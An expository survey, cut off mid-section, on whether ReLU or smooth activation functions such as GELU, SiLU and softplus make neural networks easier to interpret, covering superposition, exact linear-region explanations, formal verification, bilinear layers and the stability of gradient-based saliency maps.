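# ReLU and smooth activation functions: does the choice affect how interpretable a trained network is?

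## The activation functions and what it means to interpret a network

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation, and the fixed function is its activation function. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write the neuron as σ(w·x + b), where x is the inputs, w the weights, b the bias and σ the activation function. σ must be nonlinear, because otherwise any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

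The rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero for every negative pre-activation and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph has a corner at zero. GELU, SiLU and softplus are smooth functions with nearly the same shape. Engineers have mostly chosen among these functions for accuracy and ease of training. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs, have a different reason to care about the choice, because exact zeros and straight segments seem like they would make a network easier to interpret. Whether they do depends on what interpreting a network means, and researchers measure at least five different things they call interpretability.

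### The curves and their values

The formulas are short:

- ReLU(x) = max(0, x)
- GELU(x) = x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x
- SiLU(x) = x · logistic(x), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
- softplus(x) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx)), where β sets the sharpness of the bend

ReLU, GELU and SiLU each multiply the input by a gate between 0 and 1, as *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) makes explicit. ReLU's gate jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while the gates of GELU and SiLU open gradually. In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) derived GELU from a neuron that randomly keeps its input x with probability Φ(x) and otherwise replaces it with zero, which gives an average output of x · Φ(x). Softplus instead smooths ReLU's slope, replacing the jump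 from 0 to 1 with a gradual rise given by logistic(βx).

A single family connects most of these curves. *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) introduced Swish, x · logistic(βx), as a drop-in replacement for ReLU. At β = 0 it is the straight line x/2. At β = 1 it is SiLU, and at β = 1.702 it is an approximation to GELU that Hendrycks and Gimpel recommend when speed matters more than exactness. As β approaches infinity, the logistic factor approaches a step function, so Swish approaches ReLU.

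| Function | x = −3 | x = −1 | x = 1 | Lowest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, for every x ≤ 0 |
| GELU | −0.004 | −0.159 | 0.841 | −0.17, near x = −0.75 |
| x · logistic(1.702x) | −0.018 | −0.154 | 0.846 | −0.16, near x = −0.75 |
| SiLU | −0.142 | −0.269 | 0.731 | −0.28, near x = −1.28 |
| x · logistic(10x) | about 0 | −0.00005 | 0.99995 | −0.03, near x = −0.13 |
| softplus, β = 1 | 0.049 | 0.313 | 1.313 | above 0 everywhere |

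GELU and SiLU are not monotonic, because they dip below zero and then come back up towards it. SiLU's output, for example, is lower at a pre-activation of −1 than at −3. In *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Elfwing and colleagues located the bottom of the dip and described it as a "soft floor" that discourages large weights. The dip also means that the output alone may not identify the pre-activation. A SiLU neuron outputs −0.14 at pre-activations of both −3 and about −0.34. ReLU discards more information because it outputs zero for every negative pre-activation, but that loss is easier to describe. Softplus has no dip and never outputs exactly zero.

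The largest gap between SiLU and ReLU is 0.28, and between GELU and ReLU it is 0.17. How much these gaps matter depends on the scale of the pre-activations, because x · logistic(βx) equals SiLU(βx)/β. Multiplying a SiLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes it behave exactly like a neuron with β = 10, whose largest gap from ReLU is 0.03. Training can therefore make a nominally smooth neuron nearly as sharp as a ReLU neuron.

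### Gated units and current language models

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which contain the neurons. In most recent models, the neurons are gated units rather than the simple form σ(w·x + b). Noam Shazeer adapted gated units to transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). A gated unit computes two weighted sums of the same input, applies an activation function to the first, and multiplies the result by the second. The unit is called a SwiGLU if the activation function is SiLU, a GEGLU if it is GELU, and a ReGLU if it is ReLU.

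The multiplication allows a gated neuron to output large negative values. If the gate's sum is 3 and the other sum is −2, a SwiGLU unit outputs about −5.7, which no plain ReLU, GELU or SiLU neuron can reach. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out that such a neuron can therefore either add its output direction to the model's running state or subtract it, depending on context. They also found neurons whose slightly negative gate values matter. A plain ReLU network has both exact zeros and piecewise linearity. A ReGLU unit keeps the exact zeros but is no longer piecewise linear, because where its gate is open, its output is a product of two linear functions, which is a curve.

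According to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), the original transformer used ReLU, BERT and the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models then used GELU, and SwiGLU followed. All 18 language models surveyed in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), including Llama-3, Qwen-3, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, have smooth activation functions. The survey lists Mistral and Qwen-3 under SiLU, while *Prox* (2026) describes both as SwiGLU models. These descriptions are consistent because SiLU is the function inside SwiGLU's gate. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey of openly released models last updated in April 2026, also treats SwiGLU as the replacement for GELU.

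A current exception is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which uses squared ReLU, max(0, x)². This function keeps ReLU's exact zeros but has no corner and is not linear on the positive side. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU in models built on the Nemotron-3 design. The gap in training loss grew with scale and reached 1% in favour of SwiGLU, equivalent by the paper's estimate to roughly 20–25% faster pretraining, though SwiGLU added up to 5% running overhead.

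Interpretability played no part in these choices. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported small gains in accuracy, such as a median error of 7.89% for GELU against 8.16% for ReLU on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark. Shazeer attributed the success of gated units to "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Large recent models with a plain ReLU are scarce, and two models that differ in activation function usually differ in much else, so a clean comparison of interpretability generally requires training a matched pair.

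### Neurons, features and superposition

Much interpretability work starts from the hope that individual neurons stand for individual features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in one part of an image or the fact that a passage is in French. It is hard to define the term more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property that humans understand. They settled provisionally on a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, a definition they concede is slightly circular.

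A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Elhage and colleagues judge monosemantic neurons to be rare in large language models, and they explain this by superposition. A layer's activations are a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. Only n directions in that space can be perfectly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If each feature has its own direction, a network can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons by letting those directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is present, others appear to be slightly present too. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few of them are then present at once.

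Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

The activation function affects this because a nonlinearity can filter out small amounts of interference. A spurious signal of 0.1 with a bias of −0.2 gives a pre-activation of −0.1. ReLU turns this into exactly 0, which removes the noise, whereas SiLU outputs about −0.05, which only suppresses it relative to a real signal of 1.

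Superposition discourages features from aligning with single neurons. A privileged basis, which is Elhage and colleagues' term for a set of directions that the architecture makes special, encourages that alignment. Two layers with no activation function between them have no such directions. One could rotate the first layer's outputs by any angle, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and have the same network with entirely different "neurons". A nonlinear activation function that acts on each neuron separately prevents this, whether or not it has a corner like ReLU's. For example, ReLU turns the pre-activations (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating the pair by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1). With SiLU, the two results are about (0.73, −0.27) and (0.80, −0.80). In both cases the rotation changes the computation, so the neurons' own directions matter. *Isotropic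 Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) contrasts such functions with isotropic ones, which treat every direction alike and so single out no neurons.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested the effect with a smooth function. He trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and applied tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, along directions he had rotated away from the ordinary neurons. He swept a narrow cone through the space of activations and counted how many fell inside it. Before training, the count was low throughout. After training, it rose and fell with the cone's alignment to the rotated directions, and the activations showed no alignment with the ordinary neurons. So a smooth function is enough to draw representations towards particular directions, at least in small networks. Such alignment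 is necessary but not sufficient for readable neurons, and Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis does not guarantee that features line up with it.

### What counts as interpretable

The most direct test is whether a person can name what a neuron responds to. A rater looks at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and tries to find what they have in common, such as dates or legal citations. This is close to what most people mean by understanding a neuron, but it is slow and subjective, and the strongest activations may be misleading about the weaker ones.

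Automatic scoring replaces the rater with a language model, which writes a description of the neuron. A model then uses only that description to predict how strongly the neuron fires on new text, and the score measures how closely the predictions match the actual activations. The method scales to thousands of neurons, but the scores depend on the quality of the model's descriptions. A neuron will score badly if its behaviour is hard to put into words, even if that behaviour is simple.

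Researchers can avoid judging what a neuron means if they already know which features to look for. They can generate the training data from a fixed set of features, or label images with objects and textures, and then check how well each neuron matches one of them. A neuron that tracks something outside the list counts as a failure, even if it tracks that one thing consistently.

A more mathematical standard is whether one can write down exactly what the network computes, in a form that supports analysis. This standard concerns the whole function rather than the meaning of single neurons. An exact description can still be far too long for anyone to understand.

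Finally, saliency maps explain a single output by scoring each input, such as a pixel, by the gradient of the output with respect to it. The gradient measures how much the output would change if that input changed slightly. A useful map is stable, meaning that a negligible change to the image leaves it nearly the same, and faithful, meaning that the inputs with high scores are the ones that drive the output. Smooth functions could well have the advantage here, since ReLU's slope jumps at its corner and the gradient can jump with it.

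### The case for a link and the case against

The argument that ReLU makes networks easier to interpret is that a neuron with a negative pre-activation outputs exactly zero, so anyone explaining a particular output can ignore it without approximation. If most neurons output zero on a given input, only a few remain to be explained, each active for a specific reason that a person might be able to name. And as long as no neuron switches on or off, a plain ReLU network is exactly a linear function of its input, with coefficients that one can read off. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts ReLU networks, which are already locally linear, with models using SwiGLU or GELU, which need a modified gradient calculation that holds the nonlinear factor constant. However, the ReLU formula does not guarantee many zeros, since a neuron whose pre-activation is always positive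 never outputs one. A "dead" neuron, which outputs zero on every input, adds to the count of zeros but explains nothing. That training yields few active neurons, and that those neurons have nameable meanings, are separate empirical claims.

The similarity of the curves counts against this view. They differ by a few tenths at most, near zero, and a network can shrink even that difference by rescaling its weights. Petersen and Zech prove that networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, provided that the layer is wide enough and the activation function is not a polynomial, so networks of either kind can perform the same tasks. Both kinds of function also act on each neuron separately, which gives features a reason to align with individual neurons. The superposition account attributes polysemanticity to having more sparse features than neurons, which depends on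 the data and the size of the network rather than the activation function, and Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in networks that used ReLU. A sharp cut-off could even encourage superposition, by removing interference more cleanly than a smooth curve does. If this argument is right, networks that differ only in their activation function should have about equally readable neurons, even if one of them outputs many more exact zeros.

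## Theory: what piecewise-linear structure makes exactly explainable

An exact description of what a network computes is the only kind of interpretability that mathematics can guarantee in advance. A plain ReLU network has such a description because it is linear within each region of inputs where no neuron switches on or off. It is less clear whether the linear formulas help a person understand the network, or whether a smooth network must lack an exact description.

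### A network with two hidden neurons

Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden ReLU neurons. Their pre-activations are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is y = 2·ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). Call a neuron on if its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. The lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0 cut the plane of inputs into four regions, each with its own formula:

| Neurons that are on | Region | Output y |
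|---|---|---|
| neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 |
| first only | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 |
| second only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ + x₂ |
| both | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 |

These four lines describe the network completely. At the input (2, 1) both neurons are on, so the output is 2 + 3 − 2 = 3. A small increase in x₂ raises the output three times as much as the same increase in x₁, and this ratio is the same at every other input in the region.

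If we replace ReLU with SiLU and keep the weights, the output at (2, 1) becomes 2.79. The ReLU network's slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 3 at both (2, 1) and (3, 1), but the SiLU network's slopes change from 1.25 and 3.11 at the first point to 1.09 and 3.27 at the second. At (−1, 0), the ReLU network outputs exactly 0, while the SiLU network outputs −0.21, with both neurons contributing. The SiLU network still has an exact formula, 2·SiLU(z₁) − SiLU(z₂), but it can't be split into a short list of linear formulas.

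A network with a smooth activation function can still be described in terms of regions. In Balestriero and Baraniuk's theory, as summarised in an essay on interpretability by Black, Sharkey and colleagues, a smooth activation function assigns each input to several regions at once, with a probability for each. The network then applies an average of the regions' formulas, weighted by these probabilities. In the example, the SiLU gates at (2, 1) are 0.88 and 0.73. Multiplying them as if they were independent probabilities gives a weight of 64% to the "both" region, 24% to "first only", 9% to "second only" and 3% to "neither". The four formulas give 3, 4, −1 and 0 at this point, and their weighted average is 2.79, exactly the SiLU network's output.

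The average is a linear formula, about 1.03x₁ + 2.49x₂ − 1.76, but it is valid only at (2, 1) because the weights change with the input. It also gives the wrong slopes because it treats the gates as fixed. With ReLU, one formula gives both the output and the slopes.

Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating*, also treat activation functions as gates between simple formulas, with ReLU and SiLU differing only in how sharply the gate opens. They argue that this view makes activation functions easier to interpret because it separates those that carry the input forward, such as ReLU and SiLU, from those that use it only to choose between constants, such as tanh. This clarifies what an activation function does, but not what any neuron in a network responds to.

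### OpenBox and exact explanations

The argument for the small network extends to ReLU networks of any depth, because fixing which neurons are on removes everything nonlinear. For a network with two hidden layers, the output is

W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where the W's are weight matrices, the b's are biases, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Multiplying this out gives a single matrix of coefficients, W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, and a single constant. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, proved the general result and also described the shape of the regions. With the earlier neurons fixed, each neuron's pre-activation is linear in the input, so the condition that it stays on or off is a linear inequality. Together the inequalities enclose a convex polytope, a flat-sided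 shape with no dents.

OpenBox runs the network on an input, records which neurons are on, and computes the coefficients for that region. The coefficients for a class, one per pixel for an image, explain why the network favours or rejects that class. OpenBox can also list the inequalities that place the input in its region. It needs to compute only the regions that contain data.

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to slightly altered copies of the input. They trained small ReLU networks to tell ankle boots from bags, and coats from pullovers, in 28-by-28-pixel images, and drew 600 test images from each task. OpenBox reproduced the networks' predictions exactly. LIME's predictions differed from the networks' slightly on boots and bags and drastically on coats and pullovers, and some of its predicted probabilities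 fell outside 0 to 1. The test establishes that OpenBox's explanations are true of the network, but not that people can use them.

### Why an exact formula can be unreadable

The first difficulty is that a network can have a very large number of regions. With two inputs and one hidden layer, N neurons define N lines, which divide the plane into at most 1 + N + N(N−1)/2 regions, or 5,051 for 100 neurons. With at least as many inputs as neurons, the maximum is 2^N. Trained networks use far fewer than the maximum on real data. In the boot-and-bag network, which had 10 hidden neurons, Chu and colleagues counted 78 of the 1,024 conceivable on–off patterns. They counted 23 for coats and pullovers, and 266 out of about 4.2 million in a network with 22 hidden neurons and two inputs. But these networks are tiny. In a network with thousands of neurons, most inputs are probably the only one in their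 region, so the exact description becomes little more than a list of separate explanations.

Neighbouring regions can also have quite different coefficients. In the worked example, crossing from "second only" to "both" changes the coefficient of x₁ from −1 to 1, so increasing x₁ now raises the output instead of lowering it. The explanation changes abruptly even though the output is continuous, and gradient-based explanations have the same problem. When Chu and colleagues compared each sampled image with its nearest neighbour, the two had identical coefficients in only about half of the cases, and in the rest they lay in different regions. OpenBox was still more consistent than LIME on every image.

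Even a single formula may mean little to a person. For boots and bags, the coefficients highlighted sensible parts of the image, such as the ankle and heel. For coats and pullovers, the network was more accurate than logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier (86.8% versus 83.9%), but Chu and colleagues describe the network's coefficients as "cluttered". When they retrained the networks with weights constrained to be non-negative and mostly zero, the coefficients highlighted the collar and breast of a coat, and accuracy fell only to 86.7%. The same constraints cut the number of regions for boots and bags from 78 to 3. Both versions used ReLU, so the gain in readability came from the constraints on the weights.

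A transformer language model with ReLU neurons is not piecewise linear as a whole, because attention multiplies activations by one another and normalisation layers divide them by a measure of their size. The exact formulas for each linear region therefore apply only within each MLP layer. Their coefficients refer to that layer's input activations, and what those activations mean is usually unknown.

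### Regions as units of meaning

Regions might still matter to someone who never reads their formulas. Many researchers treat a direction in a layer's activations as representing a feature. Black and colleagues at Conjecture objected that a direction's effect depends on how strongly the network is activated along it. Doubling a layer's activations in a linear network only doubles the output, but in a ReLU network it can also switch later neurons on or off and so change which features the later layers compute.

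The "polytope lens" is a proposal to treat groups of neighbouring regions that transform activations in nearly the same way as the basic unit of meaning. Each region has a code of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. The codes of two regions that share a boundary differ in one digit, so the regions' formulas are usually similar, unless the neuron that switches has unusually large weights.

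Black and colleagues tested three predictions of this view, mainly in the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2:

- **Small regions should have one meaning.** They grouped similar activations with a clustering algorithm and found that most clusters had a single recognisable theme, such as a type of animal, an emotional state or strings of DNA. Clustering the on–off codes alone also produced coherent groups.
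- **Boundaries should separate meanings.** Region boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it became more robust in later layers.
- **Scaling should change meaning where boundaries are dense.** This prediction only partly held. The boundaries were densest where the researchers scaled activations down towards zero, but the predicted class also changed often when they scaled activations up, where boundaries were sparse.

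The clusters are evidence about what a person can name, but only weak evidence for regions in particular, because nearby activations tend to come from similar inputs. Black and colleagues expect any algorithm that groups nearby activations to give monosemantic clusters. They also used a standard method, non-negative matrix factorisation, to extract directions from the activations, and found those largely monosemantic too. They wrote that they were "not sure" whether the polytope lens is worth its extra complexity.

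GPT-2 uses GELU, so its MLP layers have no exactly linear regions, and the researchers had to impose the on–off codes by rounding its activations to ones and zeros. The codes still grouped its inputs sensibly, so whatever they capture about meaning does not seem to require an activation function with a sharp corner, like ReLU's.

### Proving properties of a network

Exact formulas are more useful to computers than to people, because a computer does not need them to be readable. One use is verification, which means proving that a network satisfies a property for every input in a given set, for example that changing each pixel by up to 1/255 never changes an image's label. A successful proof makes the property certain without explaining any of the network's neurons.

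Reluplex and its successor Marabou turn each ReLU into a choice between two sets of linear constraints. Either the pre-activation is at least zero and the output equals it, or the pre-activation is at most zero and the output is zero. Once every choice is fixed, standard algorithms can solve the remaining linear problem. To prove that the worked network never outputs more than 2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, it is enough to find the largest output in each of the four regions. These are 0, 2, 0 and 2. In a larger network, the tools avoid checking every region by postponing each choice until it is needed and by skipping neurons that cannot switch within the input set.

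*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that exact verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with only four neurons per layer. An algorithm can therefore always find the answer, but no known algorithm is fast in every case. For smooth functions such as tanh, exact verification leads to equations involving exponentials, and whether any algorithm can always solve these depends on unproven hypotheses. This worst-case difference between ReLU and smooth functions disappears if one accepts a small margin of error. The verifier then has to distinguish networks that can come within a distance δ of a forbidden output from networks that always stay more than 2δ away. With six neurons per layer, this problem is NP-complete for ReLU, GELU, Swish and tanh.

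Practical verifiers handle smooth functions by enclosing each neuron's curve between two straight lines and carrying the resulting bounds through the network. If the bounds rule out a wrong answer, the property is proved; otherwise the result is inconclusive. Until recently, specialists had to design good lines by hand for each activation function. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) introduced SLiR, a method that automates this. For a given slope m, SLiR shifts the line y = mx to the lowest position at which it lies above the whole curve. It finds the lower line in the same way, using the highest position at which the line lies below the curve. Any slope gives valid bounds, so the verifier can search for the slopes that make the final bounds tightest.

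They tested SLiR on convolutional image classifiers, with 100 images per network, against α-CROWN, the leading method of this type. The maximum pixel change was 8/255 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 1/255 for the photographs of CIFAR-10. An attack that searches for label-changing alterations provided an upper limit on how many images any verifier could certify:

| Network | Upper limit | Certified by α-CROWN | Certified by SLiR |
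|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GELU | 92 | 70 | 75 |
| MNIST, SiLU | 86 | 47 | 76 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 60 | 14 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, SiLU | 61 | 5 | 23 |

Properties of smooth networks can therefore be formally proved, though many images remain undecided. The experiment compares verification methods, so it does not measure how much easier matching ReLU networks would have been to verify. ReLU still has one advantage in principle, because splitting neurons into cases will eventually settle every question. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of the tool PyRAT promise a definite answer for ReLU networks given enough time.

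The field's main competition still centres on ReLU. In the benchmark overview in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), 21 of 25 entries list ReLU, a few include sigmoid or softmax, and none lists GELU or SiLU. The 2025 overview has the same balance. The winning tool in both years, α,β-CROWN, can also split other nonlinear functions into cases, and its developers contributed a benchmark of vision transformers to encourage such work. They shrank these transformers to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters to make them verifiable. These tools cannot currently verify a large language model, whichever activation function it uses.

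### Training a smooth network and hardening it

Since many analysis tools are built for ReLU, one could train with a smooth function and convert the network afterwards. Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *λ-GELU*, tried this with the function x · Φ(λx), which is GELU at λ = 1 and approaches ReLU as λ grows. For the first quarter of training, they learn a separate λ for each layer along with the weights. They then stop learning λ and raise it steadily to about 160 while the weights continue to adapt. At that value, the total area between the smooth gate Φ(λx) and ReLU's step is 0.005. Finally, they replace the function with ReLU without further training.

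The table gives validation accuracy before and after that replacement, both for ordinary GELU networks and for hardened ones, next to networks that used ReLU from the start:

| Dataset | ReLU from the start | GELU, then ReLU | Hardened λ-GELU, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.86 | 0.85 → 0.80 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.86 | 0.86 → 0.83 | 0.86 → 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.92 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
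| CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 0.74 → 0.67 | 0.74 → 0.72 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.71 | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.72 |

Hardening clearly reduces the damage done by replacing the activation function. On the Adult dataset, however, the hardened network had already lost four points compared with GELU before the replacement. Training with ReLU from the start did about as well as hardening or better on all five datasets, so hardening gained almost nothing. Conversion would be most valuable in language modelling, where smooth functions had a real advantage: GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 28.5 with GELU and 30.5 with ReLU on WikiText-2 (lower is better). But replacing the activation function there badly damaged the model even after hardening.

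Pérez-Corral and colleagues cite compatibility with interpretability and verification tools as a reason for their work, but they leave measuring any benefit to future research. A converted network would have exact linear regions, but interpreting those regions would still involve all the same difficulties.

### Exact analysis without corners

A function can be smooth and still allow exact analysis. A bilinear unit is a gated unit with no activation function, so it multiplies two weighted sums of its input. It has no corners or separate regions. For example, a unit that multiplies x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂ outputs x₁² − x₂² for every input. SiLU and GELU are hard to analyze this way because their gates contain exponential and Gaussian functions, and sums of these across neurons do not simplify.

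For a whole bilinear layer without biases, each output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, xᵀBx, where the matrix B depends only on the layer's weights. One can always choose B to be symmetric and then break it down into eigenvectors, a set of perpendicular directions e₁, e₂ and so on. The output becomes

λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each term measures how strongly the input matches one pattern, and its eigenvalue λ determines whether a match raises or lowers the output, and by how much. In the example, the patterns are the two inputs, with eigenvalues 1 and −1.

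Lee Sharkey, who co-led the polytope essay, made the case for bilinear layers in *A Technical Note on Bilinear Layers for Interpretability* (2023). He showed that a bilinear layer can be expressed using only linear operations and a three-dimensional array of numbers, so researchers can include it in a mathematical account of transformers that had previously covered only attention. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues then applied the eigenvector method to trained networks in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). In image classifiers and small language models, a few eigenvectors accounted for much of what a layer did, and the researchers could often recognise the patterns. Using the weights alone, they also found signs of overfitting, constructed images that fooled a classifier, and traced parts of a language model's computation.

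These results help people understand a network more than a list of linear regions does, because each pattern applies to every input. One limit is that a squared term responds equally to a pattern and to its exact opposite. Another is that stacking bilinear layers quickly complicates the formula, since two layers produce products of four inputs and ten layers produce products of 1,024. As with ReLU in a transformer, the exact description is manageable for one layer at a time.

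## Gradient-based explanations under sharp and smooth activations

A saliency map requires only the slope of the output with respect to each input at a single point, not a formula for the whole network. Smooth activation functions make these maps more stable, but it is harder to establish whether they also make the maps more faithful.

The main experiments date from 2019 to 2021, mostly on image classifiers, and use two designs. In some, researchers took a trained ReLU network and replaced ReLU with softplus only to compute the explanation. In others, they trained the network with softplus from the start. The first design can improve the explanation map of a ReLU network, but only the second gives direct evidence about whether networks trained with smooth functions are easier to explain.

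### The gradient of a single neuron

The slope of softplus at a pre-activation z is logistic(βz), so a single neuron with output softplus(w·x) has the input gradient logistic(βw·x)·w. The gradient always points along w, and only its length changes with the input.

For a softplus neuron with z = w·x, the gradient with respect to the input x is pw, where p = logistic(βz). As z changes, p changes at a rate of βp(1 − p), which is at most β/4 because p(1 − p) peaks at 1/4 when p is one half. Moving the input a small distance d along w changes z by |w|d, so p changes by at most β|w|d/4 and the gradient by at most β|w|²d/4. The neuron's curvature is therefore at most β|w|²/4, and a smaller β gives a steadier gradient map. No bound of this kind exists for ReLU, because its gradient jumps from 0 to w as w·x goes from negative to positive.

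For example, let w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and move the input from (−0.006, −0.008) to (0.006, 0.008). The distance is only 0.02, but the pre-activation crosses zero, from −0.05 to 0.05:

| Function | Gradient before | Gradient after | Size of change | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| softplus, β = 1 | (1.46, 1.95) | (1.54, 2.05) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| softplus, β = 10 | (1.13, 1.51) | (1.87, 2.49) | 1.22 | 1.25 |
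| softplus, β = 100 | (0.02, 0.03) | (2.98, 3.97) | 4.93 | 12.5 |
| ReLU | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 | none |

Away from zero, ReLU's gradient is steadier than softplus's. If the pre-activation rises from 1 to 2, ReLU's gradient stays the same, while that of softplus with β = 1 changes by about 0.15. Smoothing spreads ReLU's jump in gradient at zero over a wider range of inputs, but the total change is the same. This still helps in a large network, where any image is likely to lie close to the thresholds of many neurons.

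The slope of SiLU changes at a rate of at most 0.5 and that of GELU at most 0.80, so they are about as sharp as softplus with β = 2 and β = 3.2 respectively. Softplus results at those values are therefore a rough guide to the activation functions that current models use.

### Changing an explanation without changing the prediction

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that the explanation maps of ReLU networks can be very unstable. They made a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog that left the network's output almost the same but turned the explanation map into that of a cat photograph. In another example, the manipulated map contained a legible sentence stating that it had been manipulated.

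The method starts from an image x and searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation, t is the map the attacker wants, g is the network's output, and γ sets the balance between the two aims. The search follows the slope of this quantity, which depends on how the gradient itself changes with the image. For a ReLU network that second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the search has nothing to follow. The researchers got round this by running the search on a copy of the network with softplus, and then testing the altered image on the original ReLU network.

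"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" reports attacks on six explanation methods for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, using 100 images per method. The explanations of the altered images closely matched the target maps, no predicted class changed, and the typical change in the output was around 0.001. Three other architectures gave similar results.

Their theory concerns the surface of all images that share the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient a lot. For a softplus network, they proved that the normalised gradient changes by at most β·C·d between two images on the surface, where d is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface and C depends on the weights. With ReLU, the surface has creases where the curvature is infinite. The theorem bounds only the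 worst case, so it does not guarantee that a particular softplus network has steadier explanation maps than a particular ReLU network.

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a defence called β-smoothing, which keeps the ReLU network for predictions but computes the explanation with softplus instead of ReLU. A β of around 1 worked well. On images an attacker had already altered, lowering β restored the original map. They then attacked the smoothed explanations directly, with β = 0.8. For all six methods, the resulting maps resembled the targets less than before, even though the alterations to the images were as large or slightly more visible. This is good evidence that smoothing protects an explanation, but the experiment used only ReLU networks.

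### Smoothing as an average over noise

SmoothGrad, an earlier method for cleaning up saliency maps, makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a single neuron this is equivalent to replacing ReLU with softplus.

Each noisy copy of the input gives a ReLU gradient of w if the noisy pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. The average gradient is therefore w multiplied by the probability that the noisy pre-activation is positive. If the noise in the pre-activation follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve close to the Gaussian, this probability is logistic(βw·x), which is exactly the slope of softplus. More noise corresponds to a smaller β.

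The equivalence between β-smoothing and SmoothGrad is not exact in deeper networks, but there the two methods still gave visually similar maps and comparable protection against manipulation. β-smoothing needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, proved a related result for networks of any depth. If the output never exceeds F in magnitude and the noise has standard deviation σ, the SmoothGrad map changes by at most 2F/σ² per unit of distance between inputs. This holds for ReLU networks too, so a user can get steady maps from them by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input.

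### Training with a smooth function

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) ran the more relevant experiment in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, training the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ReLU and with softplus at four values of β. They also varied weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, because the bound on curvature depends on the size of the weights as well as β.

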